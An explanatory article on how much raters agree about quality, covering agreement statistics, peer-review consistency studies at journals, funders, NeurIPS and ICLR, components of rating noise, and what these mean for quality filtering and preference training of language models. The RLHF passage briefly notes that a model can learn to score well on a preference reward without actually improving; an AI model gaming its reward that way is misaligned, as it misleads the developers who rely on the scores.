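# Low agreement among raters about quality, and what it means for selecting AI training data

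## What rater agreement is, and where quality ratings enter training data

Rater agreement is the extent to which people who independently judge the same things reach the same judgment. Researchers measure it when their data are opinions rather than instrument readings, such as physicians' interpretations of scans or reviewers' scores for journal manuscripts. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also depend on it. They choose much of a model's training text by its estimated quality and later adjust the model toward the responses that raters liked best, treating quality as a single score in both steps.

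People who judge writing and research agree with one another only weakly, as studies of peer review in particular have found. The reason they disagree affects what a model can learn from their scores. If the disagreement is mostly random error, averaging over more raters will reduce the error. If raters hold different but stable ideas of good writing, the average may not match any rater's view. Averaging also won't remove a bias that all the raters share.

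A rater is anyone or anything that judges quality, such as a peer reviewer, an editor, a paid annotator or a language model. An item is what a rater judges, such as a manuscript, a web page or a pair of model responses.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. But raters who guess also agree some of the time, and Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that the amount of chance agreement varies between studies. Two raters who pick labels evenly at random will match on half of the items if there are two labels, but on only a third if there are three. Chance agreement is far higher when one label is much more common than the others. In a chapter on annotation, Artstein gives the extreme case of a biological text of about 19,000 words and symbols, of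 which only some 200 belong to passages that rename a gene. Two annotators who marked completely different sets of 200 would still agree that 98% of the text has nothing to do with renaming.

Kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than guessing would produce. Suppose two raters decide whether web pages are well written, and each says yes to half of them. If they answered at random, both would say yes to 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the pages and both would say no to another 25%, so the expected agreement is 50%. If they actually agree on 73% of the pages, kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46.

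Now suppose that each rater says yes to 90% of the pages. Expected agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If the raters agree on 90% of the pages, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, slightly lower than before, even though agreement has risen from 73% to 90%. Kappa is low because the raters often disagree about which pages to reject. Out of 100 pages, both accept 85, both reject 5, and they split on 10, so when one rater rejects a page, the other rejects it only half the time.

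Kappa has several versions. Cohen's version computes chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label, while the version for larger groups, usually called Fleiss' kappa, pools everyone's labels first. The choice seldom matters much. In an example from Artstein and Poesio with two raters and 70% agreement, the two methods give 0.348 and 0.341.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

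alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

so that 1 again means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It can also count a near miss as less serious than a wide one, which matters for scores on a scale. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four observers give values from 1 to 5 to a dozen items. Alpha is 0.74 if every mismatch counts the same and 0.85 if mismatches count by their squared distance. An alpha for scores on a scale is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it.

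The effect in the worked example also appears in real data. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated 14 text-classification tasks from published political science, each independently labeling 100 texts per task. Pairs of raters agreed 90% of the time on whether a text concerned commercial issues, and alpha was 0.37. They agreed only 72% of the time on gun control, but alpha was 0.41. Few texts in the commercial task belonged to the category, so most of the agreement was on easy negatives. With so few positives, one changed label can also move alpha considerably, so the small gap between 0.37 and 0.41 is not evidence of a real difference.

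For numerical scores, researchers often report the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For ratings of quality, the variance of interest is the variance between items:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + unwanted variance)

An ICC of 0.3 means that 30% of the variation in scores comes from differences between the items. The other 70% comes from the raters and anything else that affected the scores. When this unwanted variation is at least as large as the variation between items, the ICC is 0.5 or below, which Liljequist and colleagues regard as evidently poor. The absolute-agreement ICC also falls when one rater is always a point harsher than the rest, while the consistency ICC ignores such constant differences.

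An ICC can describe one rater or the average of several, and the two figures can be very far apart. Averaging over k raters leaves the variance between items as it was but divides independent rater error by k. If R is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average is

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, a group of 265 people scored the accuracy of six items. The ICC of these scores was 0.31 for one rater and 0.99 for the average of all 265. The second figure means that another crowd of the same kind would probably arrive at nearly the same average, not that the people had similar opinions.

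### Reliability and validity

All of these coefficients measure reliability, which is how far repeated or independent ratings of the same items agree. Validity is how far a rating measures what it is meant to measure. Unreliable ratings are unlikely to be valid, since raters who contradict one another cannot all be right about the same fact. But reliable ratings can also be invalid because, as Artstein and Poesio note, two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

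*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports experiments in which participants read short self-descriptions of the kind found on dating, job and hospitality sites, and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. In the three main experiments, participants were right only 50 to 52% of the time, which is about chance. Yet their answers agreed with one another more than chance would produce (Fleiss' kappa 0.07). This agreement was very weak, but since it did not come from recognizing who had written the texts, it had to come from shared habits of reading. For example, participants took long words and unusual word pairs as signs of AI, although people had written most of the texts that contained them.

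In a follow-up that bears directly on language-model training, Jakesch and colleagues trained programs to predict participants' answers and used them to select AI-written descriptions that would seem human. New participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the descriptions people had written. Selection could exploit the raters' shared mistake even though their agreement had a kappa of only 0.07.

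That experiment had a correct answer to check against. Ratings of quality usually don't, so it can be harder to notice when a high reliability figure is misleading. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, examined 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles that a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers had scored under the same instructions. For coherence, the reliability of a single rater was 0.56 among the experts and 0.49 among the crowdworkers, and the reliability of the panel averages was 0.79 and 0.83. Both sets of averages are reliable by the usual standards, but the correlation between them was 0.04.

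The panels evidently responded to different things. Differences among the 16 systems that wrote the summaries explained 18 to 34% of the variance in the experts' scores, depending on the quality being rated, but about 1% of the variance in the crowd's, no more than chance would give. The crowd's scores varied instead with the news article, so they could not show which system writes better summaries, however consistent they were. Narayanan concludes only that one panel cannot substitute for the other, not that the experts were right. The experts also had the advantage of revising their scores after seeing their colleagues'. Their alpha rose from 0.41, below the crowd's 0.49, to 0.71 after this step.

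How good an automatic rater looks also depends on the panel it is compared with. A language model that scored the same summaries had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), even model raters with agreement as high as 0.90 can produce too many false findings of a difference, because the remaining disagreement may lean in one direction.

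A change to a rating task can also make it more reliable but less valid. Nakamura and colleagues give the example of replacing a judgment with a keyword count, which anyone can reproduce but which may no longer capture the concept. Agreement can also rise without this loss of validity, because raters understand the task better. When they rewrote the vague instructions for one of their tasks, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, alpha among the three raters rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Some apparent differences of opinion are differences in how people understood the question, and questions about "quality" are unusually vague.

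### From web text to a finished model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust it to improve its predictions. The model learns most of what it can use about language and the world in this phase, so the choice of text matters a great deal.

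Much of that text comes from the web. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, report that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, holds around 250 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion each month. Developers can't use all of it and wouldn't want to, so they typically keep the languages they need, apply simple rules about length and formatting, and remove duplicates and toxic material. They also try to keep only "high quality" text, and this is the first point at which someone's idea of quality affects what a model learns.

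The usual tool for selecting pretraining documents by quality is a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort items into categories and often gives each item a score. A quality filter is a classifier that scores documents and keeps the high-scoring ones. Albalak and colleagues describe any such method as a function that gives each document a number and a rule that acts on the number. The number might be the estimated probability that a page is a Wikipedia article, and the rule might be to keep everything above 0.9. Human judgment enters through the examples and the threshold, and the classifier applies it to billions of pages, far more than a panel of raters could read.

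A quality rule can also set how often a model sees a document. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI released the data and code of every stage. The team assembled a pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, using quality-aware upsampling, which lets a model see some documents more than once. A shorter phase followed, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then another on long documents. For the 32-billion-parameter model, these three phases took about 47 of the 56 days of training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a larger figure of 23.8 trillion tokens, which the company calls diverse, curated and high-quality.

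Pretraining produces a model that can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is meant to fix this. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Judgments of quality then shape the model at a second point, when raters compare two or more responses to the same request and choose the better one. The records of these choices are called preference data. Developers can use them to train a reward model, which scores any response, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the rater is now often another language model. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) notes that some methods skip the reinforcement learning and train the language model directly on the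 preferences.

Some post-training doesn't depend on opinion, because a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run a piece of code. Developers use such checks as rewards wherever they can. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents in detail Amazon's recipe for post-training an open model. RLHF is the last of its eight stages and is used to improve open-ended responses that no program can verify. The developers put it last partly because a model can learn to score well on a preference reward without getting better, and a late stage gives it less time to do so. The stage still raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing test, where taste matters most, from 38.6% to 53.0%.

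Quality ratings therefore have the most influence where checking is hardest, in the choice of pretraining text and in the style and substance of open-ended answers. In both cases, each item usually ends up with one number. A page that every rater finds mediocre can have the same average as one that half of them admire and half dislike, and a model trained on the average cannot tell the two apart.

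## How far reviewers and editors agree about quality

Most evidence on how well experts agree about quality comes from peer review. Journals, funders and conferences routinely ask several specialists to judge the same manuscript or proposal, and researchers have often compared their scores. One conference has also twice put a sample of its papers through the full review process with two separate committees.

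### Journals and funders

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies of agreement among journal reviewers, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean ICC for a single reviewer was 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.40. Where studies reported kappa instead, the mean was 0.17. An ICC of 0.34 means that two reviewers' scores for the same manuscript correlate at about 0.34. If scores follow a normal distribution and one reviewer puts a manuscript in the better half of submissions, a second reviewer has about a 61% chance of doing the same, compared with 50% by guessing.

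The true figure may be lower than the mean of 0.34, which allows reliability to differ from study to study. Assuming the same true reliability for every study gives large studies more weight and lowers the mean to 0.23. Large studies reported less agreement than small ones, and studies that described the rating scale their reviewers used reported less than studies that did not. Bornmann and colleagues conclude that reports of high agreement are less credible than reports of low agreement.

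Grant reviewers agree no better. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) analyzed 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund and found a single-rater ICC of 0.26. The largest study of this kind, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, all on a 1–7 scale. It was a registered report, meaning that peer reviewers approved its hypotheses and methods before the analysis began. After exclusions, mainly of applications without two reviews of the same type, 89,284 reviews remained.

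Hesselberg and colleagues call the reliability of these reviews moderate, with ICCs of 0.50 to 0.65 for the average of all the reviews an application received, typically three to five. For a single reviewer, the ICCs in the same data were only 0.18 to 0.29. The single-reviewer range is the one to compare with the Austrian result, and with the 0.17 to 0.37 that the Norwegian team cite from an early study of the US National Science Foundation. With single-reviewer ICCs of 0.18 to 0.29, a funder would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application for the average to reach an ICC of 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability.

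The team also examined when reviewers disagree most. They measured how far each score lay from its application's average score, a distance of 0.57 points on average, and tested 15 predictions about what would change this distance. Four predictions held up, seven showed no significant effect, and four showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Reviewers of the same gender disagreed about 2% less than an even mix, and reviewers with a deeper assignment disagreed 6% less than ordinary panel members. The size of the grant and the share of young reviewers made no detectable difference. Disagreement fell by about 12% over ten years. Reviewers whom the funder had picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed 15% more than the others, which was the largest effect and the opposite of what the team had predicted.

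Hesselberg and colleagues found that removing each reviewer's general tendency to score high or low reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement depended on the particular application, or on how a particular reviewer responded to it. They therefore expect little improvement from retraining or replacing reviewers, and a somewhat larger but still modest one from clearer criteria.

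### The same papers before two committees

Low agreement between single reviewers would matter less if a committee could correct for it. Two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested this. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the first in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. As the conference's program chairs in 2014, they divided the reviewers at random into two groups and sent about a tenth of the submissions to both. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference received more than five times as many papers. Each copy of a paper had its own reviewers and its own area chair, who, like an editor, weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. The committees did not know that anyone else was judging the same paper.

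| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Acceptances by each committee | 43 and 44 | 206 and 195 |
| Papers that both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions expected from random choice | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of acceptances that the other committee shared | 50.6% | 49.4% |

In both years, each committee accepted about half of the papers that the other accepted. Two committees choosing at random would have shared about 23% of their acceptances in 2021, so the agreement was better than chance. The conference grew between the two years, but the level of agreement did not visibly change.

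Some of the split decisions were close calls. Area chairs could mark a recommendation as one that might go up or down a step, and if these near misses count as agreement, the share of split decisions in 2021 drops from 23% to 16%. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. Normally only one committee reviews a paper, so its authors would see matching reviews and have good reason to trust the decision.

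Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in the 2014 scores was opinion that a paper's other reviewers did not share. Two reviews of one paper would then correlate at about 0.50. They treat this as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores, but averages should correlate more strongly than single reviews. If single reviews correlate at 0.50, averages of three independent reviews should correlate at 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 between such averages implies only about 0.29 for single reviews. Members of a committee apparently agreed with one another more than they would have agreed with an outsider.

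### What discussion changes

Scores from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, suggest how this can happen. ICLR publishes its reviewers' scores, and two analyses from 2026 reach very different figures. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates that the correlation between two first-round reviews of the same paper fell every year, from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027. Over the same period, the number of papers grew from 4,833 to 40,458. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) analyzes 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025 and attributes between 0.38 and 0.58 of the variance in scores to the paper, with no significant trend. In models of this type, the paper's share of the variance is also the expected correlation between two reviews, so the two sets of figures can be compared.

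The models are similar too, but the scores were recorded at different times. After the first round of reviews, authors reply in a rebuttal, the reviewers discuss the paper, and some of them change their scores. Huang had only the final scores, because the conference's website overwrites the earlier ones. Arbuzov and colleagues fitted their own model to the final scores of 2023 to 2025 and obtained 0.43, 0.41 and 0.43, almost exactly Huang's values. For 2023 they also had copies of the scores from three dates, which gave an estimated correlation of 0.27 in the week when the reviews came out, 0.31 two weeks later and 0.43 at the end.

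Among papers that were not withdrawn in 2025, reviewers raised 30% of their scores and lowered 1.5%. They were most likely to change scores that were well below their colleagues'. They raised half of the scores that were more than 2.5 points below the others, but lowered only about 5% of those at least 2.5 points above. The correlation between two recorded scores for the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33. Most of that increase came from papers that the conference eventually accepted, whose scores rose more than those of other papers.

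A reviewer may raise a score because the rebuttal cleared up a mistake, or only to go along with colleagues. The final scores look the same in both cases, so, as Huang points out, a model that uses only those scores attributes all of the added agreement to the paper. One way to check is to have a second committee review the same papers. If discussion brought each committee closer to the merits of a paper, the two committees should also move closer to each other. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely changed, from 0.575 before the discussion to 0.586 after it.

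Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment with grant panels modeled on those of the US National Institutes of Health, in which discussion raised agreement within panels but lowered it between them. In another study they cite, two panels judged 65 medical proposals, and the kappa between them was 0.23 whether the panels discussed the proposals or averaged their members' scores. Members of a panel hear the same arguments and adjust to one another, but another panel starts with different opinions and has a different discussion, so it can reach a different conclusion with equal confidence.

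The NeurIPS comparison may have hidden a benefit of discussion, because some authors put more work into their replies for the copy that seemed likelier to succeed, which would have lowered agreement between the two committees. Still, Huang's own check suggests that independent committees would agree less than final scores imply. With four reviewers per committee, Huang's model predicts a correlation of 0.67 between two committees, well above the 0.586 at NeurIPS. The NeurIPS figure corresponds to a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.26, close to the first-round estimates from ICLR. Differences between the two conferences may explain part of the gap between 0.67 and 0.586.

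Reviewers can agree more while the selection of papers gets worse. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a conference in which score changes contained no new information about the papers. They defined quality as what independent reviewers of a paper have in common, and gave the first-round scores as much noise as they had found in real ones. They then adjusted each score as a real reviewer had, choosing one who started with the same score and differed from the other reviewers by a similar amount. With the 2025 data, the correlation between reviewers rose from 0.15 to 0.26. But the share of selected papers that truly belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%, and the 2024 data gave a similar drop. Only about a third of the papers added to the selection by the score changes belonged there, compared with half of those removed.

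The list got worse because a low score is evidence against a paper, even if weak, and raising it to match the others discards that evidence. The simulation shows that agreement can rise without judgment improving. Real rebuttals contain information, though, so it doesn't show that ICLR's discussions make its decisions worse. The three experts who scored machine-written news summaries also agreed more after seeing one another's scores, and that increase doesn't prove their judgment improved either.

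### Editors

Agreement among editors is harder to measure, because usually only one editor or team decides on a manuscript. In the best-known test, summarized by Arbuzov and colleagues, Peters and Ceci (1982) resubmitted twelve published psychology articles to journals as new manuscripts. Nine reached reviewers, and eight of those were rejected. This result rests on only nine decisions, and a journal that rejects most submissions would reject most of these articles again even if its judgments were somewhat better than chance. The test also cannot separate the editors' part in the outcome from the reviewers'.

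Conference records give more evidence of how far the people who make the final choice agree. At NeurIPS in 2021, the area chairs and more senior chairs also selected a few papers for talks and special mention. Among the papers in the experiment, one committee chose 29 and the other chose 25, with three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that these choices also depend on how many people a paper might interest, and judging that may be more a matter of taste than scoring a paper is.

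Area chairs also seem to treat the same score differently in different subjects. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared 50,289 ICLR papers by topic. Among papers with an average score of about 5, acceptance rates averaged 53% in the five topics where they were highest and 7% in the five where they were lowest, but in 2026 the median difference between two topics at that score was about 6 percentage points. An area chair may have good reasons to treat a 5 in one field as better than a 5 in another, such as knowing that the first field's reviewers are strict or having read their reviews. Anyone who used the score alone as a label for quality would lose those reasons.

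### Disagreement that does not mean poor judgment

The ICC depends on how much the items vary in quality as well as on the raters. Suppose the quality of applications has a variance of 1 and each reviewer's error also has a variance of 1. The ICC is then 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50. If the funder first screens out the weak applications and the variance in quality drops to 0.25, the ICC falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.20, even though the reviewers are as good as before. Statisticians call this range restriction. Erosheva and colleagues (2021), in work on grant review that Arbuzov and colleagues cite, showed that estimates from a narrow range of proposals are often near zero, and warned against treating them as proof that the review was arbitrary.

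Reviewers can be further apart and still have a higher ICC if the proposals themselves vary more. In the Norwegian data, reviewers at the Foundation Dam differed from an application's average score by 0.54 points, the least of the four funders, while reviewers at the Kavli Trust differed by 1.00 point, the most. Yet the single-reviewer ICC was lower at Dam (0.18) than at Kavli (0.26), because Dam's scores were bunched together and Kavli's were spread widely. This may also help explain why Mutz and colleagues found higher ICCs in the humanities than in most other fields, while Hesselberg and colleagues found that scores in the humanities were the furthest apart.

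Range restriction also accounts for part of the decline in agreement at ICLR. From 2023 to 2025, the variance among reviewers' scores for the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. The variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, as scores of 8, a clear acceptance, became rarer. The submissions may have become more alike, or reviewers may have grown reluctant to give high scores, but the data are not enough to determine which.

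This objection changes what we can conclude about reviewers from a low ICC, but it does not make their decisions more stable. NeurIPS drew its test papers at random from everything it received, and half of the accepted list still changed. Hesselberg and colleagues argue that if a different set of reviewers would probably reverse a funding decision, the process is unreliable whatever the cause. The range of quality does matter when applying these figures to training data. People who submit a paper or a grant proposal have already decided that it is worth an expert's time, whereas a random sample of web pages includes a lot of junk. Raters would probably agree more easily about such a sample. Peer review is a closer guide to choices among texts that have all passed a first screening.

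The 2021 experiment does not show that reviewers agree better on weak work than on strong work, though they may. The other committee would have overturned 50.6% of acceptances and only 14.9% of rejections, but the same 203 split decisions produce both percentages, and the second is smaller because there were many more rejections. Random choice would have overturned 77.3% of acceptances and 22.7% of rejections, so the committees overturned about 35% fewer than chance in both cases.

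The conference's decisions would have been more arbitrary if it had been more selective. Their advantage over chance would have fallen from 35% to 25% if the conference had accepted only 16% of submissions, and to 8% if it had accepted only the papers chosen for talks and special mention, about 3% of submissions. If it had also accepted the papers that area chairs marked as near misses, for a total of about 34% of submissions, the advantage would have stayed at 35%.

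Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence checked how often the 2014 papers had been cited. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, which was not significant. Among the rejected papers they could trace to publication elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of merit, and accepted papers cover a limited range of scores, which would weaken any correlation. But the finding is consistent with the committees' difficulty agreeing on the best papers.

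Finally, a funder or editor may want reviewers who disagree. Specialists in different subjects notice different strengths and faults, and a panel whose members all thought alike would miss more. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, examined 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications, each reviewed by two people who did not confer. Reviewers who rated their own expertise higher gave harsher scores. They may have spotted weaknesses that others missed. If so, the difference between an expert's score and a less expert colleague's is informative, and averaging the two would lose some of that information.

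Whether experts disagree more also depends on the measure. In the Norwegian study, the distance between scores was larger among specialists. At ICLR in 2023, scores for the same paper also varied more among confident reviewers than among less confident ones, with a variance of 2.34 compared with 2.02. But confident reviewers' scores differed much more from one paper to another, so they correlated better, at 0.27 compared with 0.20. People who know a subject well may use more of the scale, which pushes their scores for a single paper further apart even though they are better at distinguishing between papers.

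Cortes and Lawrence also argue against pursuing agreement for its own sake, since two committees that selected papers by the number of references would agree perfectly but choose badly. They suggest that some inconsistency may be useful because any process will make mistakes, and inconsistency keeps the same kind of paper from being rejected every time.

Some researchers propose that disagreement among reviewers can point to bold work that might pay off. Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, tested this on 227 funded biomedical applications, most of which about ten reviewers had scored. Applications with better average scores led to more citations, and those with the best scores earned about twice the average for their field and year. The amount of disagreement did not predict citations. This supports averaging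 scores, but the test covered only the 11% of applications that won funding. An application that one reviewer loved and the others doubted would seldom have had a high enough average to be funded, so the study could not show how such proposals, for which the argument is strongest, would have turned out.

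## What disagreement consists of, and what averaging removes

Two people can give an essay different scores because one marks more harshly, because they value different things in writing, or because one of them was tired. Averaging more people's scores reduces the effect of all these differences, but not of an error that everyone makes. How much averaging helps therefore depends on what the scores consist of, which is easiest to see by writing a rating as a sum.

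### The parts of a rating

rating = overall average + merit + shared bias + severity + pattern noise + occasion noise

Merit is how much better or worse an item is than the average item, in the sense of quality raters are supposed to judge. Shared bias is how much raters as a group overrate or underrate that item, for example because it is long. Merit and shared bias together make up the shared component, the part of a rating that raters have in common. Severity is a rater's general tendency to score low or high. Pattern noise is a rater's stable, personal reaction to particular kinds of item, such as a fondness for humor. Occasion noise is the part of a rating that would change if the same rater judged the same item on another day.

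Suppose essays average 60 points out of 100, and a reader gives one of them 68. Anyone who uses the score sees only the total, which combines several effects. The essay's merit might add 6 points, and its length another 3 that any reader would have given it. This reader is harsh and takes off 4, but likes the essay's jokes and adds 5. The reader is also tired and takes off another 2.

The vocabulary of noise comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article that applies their ideas to radiation treatment for cancer, gives their two formulas:

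mean squared error = bias² + noise²

noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise is the variation in severity between raters. Kahneman and his co-authors count occasion noise as part of pattern noise, whereas here pattern noise means only the stable part. They also use "bias" to mean the average error over all items, which is different from shared bias. If raters overrate every essay by five points, the ranking and any selection based on it stay the same. Shared bias varies from item to item, so it changes which items rank highest.

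If the parts are independent, meaning that one gives no information about another, their variances add up to the variance of the ratings, and researchers can estimate how much each part contributes. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

| Part of the rating | Share of the variance |
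|---|---|
| Shared component (merit and shared bias) | 60.2% |
| Severity | 16.7% |
| Pattern noise | 15.3% |
| Occasion noise | 7.8% |

The ratings alone are not enough to split the first row any further. If all 12 models liked an essay, it may have been good, or it may have had some feature they all overvalue.

The harshest model scored the essays 219 points lower on average than the most lenient one. Yet every model's scores had a similar correlation with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation ignores constant differences. Severity matters most when there is a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harsher models. After Sunkavalli corrected Nova Lite's average using 100 essays with human scores, this share fell to 10%, but another 16% of the essays now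 passed on Nova Lite's scores despite failing on the human ones.

Severity has the same effect on a rule that keeps everything above a fixed score, but it doesn't affect a rule that keeps the top tenth if the same raters score every item. Severity seems to matter less among people, since correcting for it reduced disagreement among Norwegian grant reviewers by only about 1.5%. The calculations below leave it out.

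### Why some items need a second reading

When each rater judges each item only once, it is impossible to distinguish pattern noise from occasion noise. A reader who gives an essay five points more than expected may always like essays of that kind, or may have been in a good mood.

A second reading by the same person separates them. Merit, shared bias and the reader's own taste are the same both times, so any difference between the two scores is occasion noise. With severity left out, the two relevant correlations are

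correlation between two raters = shared component / total variance

correlation between one rater's two readings = (shared component + pattern noise) / total variance

Subtracting the first from the second gives the share of pattern noise. Raters need to rate only some of the items twice, because the aim is to estimate how large each kind of noise is in general, not its value for every score. The second reading must be fresh, because raters who remember their first score and repeat it will make occasion noise look smaller than it is.

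Suppose two readers each mark the same essays twice, and one reader's scores correlate with the other's at 0.31. If each reader's own two sets of scores correlate at 0.80, pattern noise makes up 0.49 of the variance and occasion noise 0.20, so the readers have firm tastes that differ. If each reader's two sets correlate at only 0.40, pattern noise is 0.09 and occasion noise 0.60, so the readers have hardly any stable personal tastes. Asking one reader to mark the essays many times and averaging the results could raise reliability from 0.31 to at most 0.39 in the first case, because that reader's taste would remain in the average. In the second case, reliability could rise to 0.78.

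In language models, much of the occasion noise comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Sunkavalli found that the chosen temperature produced between 38% and 100% of the variation in a model's repeated scores. Setting the temperature to zero makes a model more consistent but doesn't remove its preferences or its severity.

Human disagreement can also be mostly stable. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) presents a statistical framework for human labeling and tests it on a case where annotators also judged one another's labels. Lasting differences between individuals and consistent patterns in who agreed with whom explained the disagreement better than random error did.

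The share of personal taste also depends on the question. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* found that judgments were mostly shared for directly observable qualities, such as masculinity, and mostly personal for more complex ones, such as trustworthiness. Writing quality is surely closer to trustworthiness, although a study of faces can't show how large the personal part is for texts. The shared part was also larger for yes-or-no answers than for scales with several points, so the answer format can change how much raters appear to agree.

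### Fifty-three readers and 300 essays

The classic study of what readers disagree about when they judge writing comes from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American organization that develops exams. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) asked 53 readers to grade 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers wanted to bring out the differences of opinion among readers when nobody imposes a standard.

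Readers could choose from nine grades, and 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades. No paper received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31. More than half of the variation in grades was either random (occasion noise) or peculiar to one reader (individual taste).

Diederich and colleagues used factor analysis to find out whether the rest reflected a single standard. They looked for a small number of underlying dimensions that would produce the correlations between all pairs of readers. If readers all applied the same standard and differed only by chance, one dimension would be enough. The researchers found substantial agreement on general merit, but they also identified five "schools of thought," groups of readers who agreed with one another more than this general agreement could explain.

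Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, names the five factors as ideas, mechanics (such as grammar and spelling), organization, wording, and what the researchers called flavor, roughly the style and personality that come through in the writing. Each school of readers favored one of these. The schools did not simply follow the readers' professions, since readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another.

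An earlier ETS study, Torgerson and Green's *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (1950), was less certain that such schools exist. It applied a similar method to 20 readers and 38 essays and found one large general factor and three weak group factors, which Torgerson and Green thought might be due to chance. The 1961 study had many more readers and essays, so its groups are less likely to be accidental. Still, the number of factors a researcher reports depends partly on judgment, so the finding that some of the disagreement was systematic matters more than the exact count of five.

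A later ETS study, *Perceptions of Writing Skills*, gives some idea of what readers have in common. Readers rated 20 characteristics of essays from a 1979 College Board test, after other readers had given each essay an overall score. Organization, transitions, supporting evidence and original ideas influenced the overall scores more than sentence structure or vocabulary did.

Diederich later turned the factors into a weighted scale for grading essays, which other researchers used for more than two decades. Critics have blamed the 1961 study for reducing writing to a handful of criteria. Haswell, formerly one of them, argues that Diederich wanted to give teachers a common vocabulary for resolving their differences, not to give each paper a single score. Adding up the scale's eight subscores hides the disagreement the study found. An essay with strong ideas and poor spelling can have the same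 total as a dull, correct one, though two of the schools would rank them in opposite orders.

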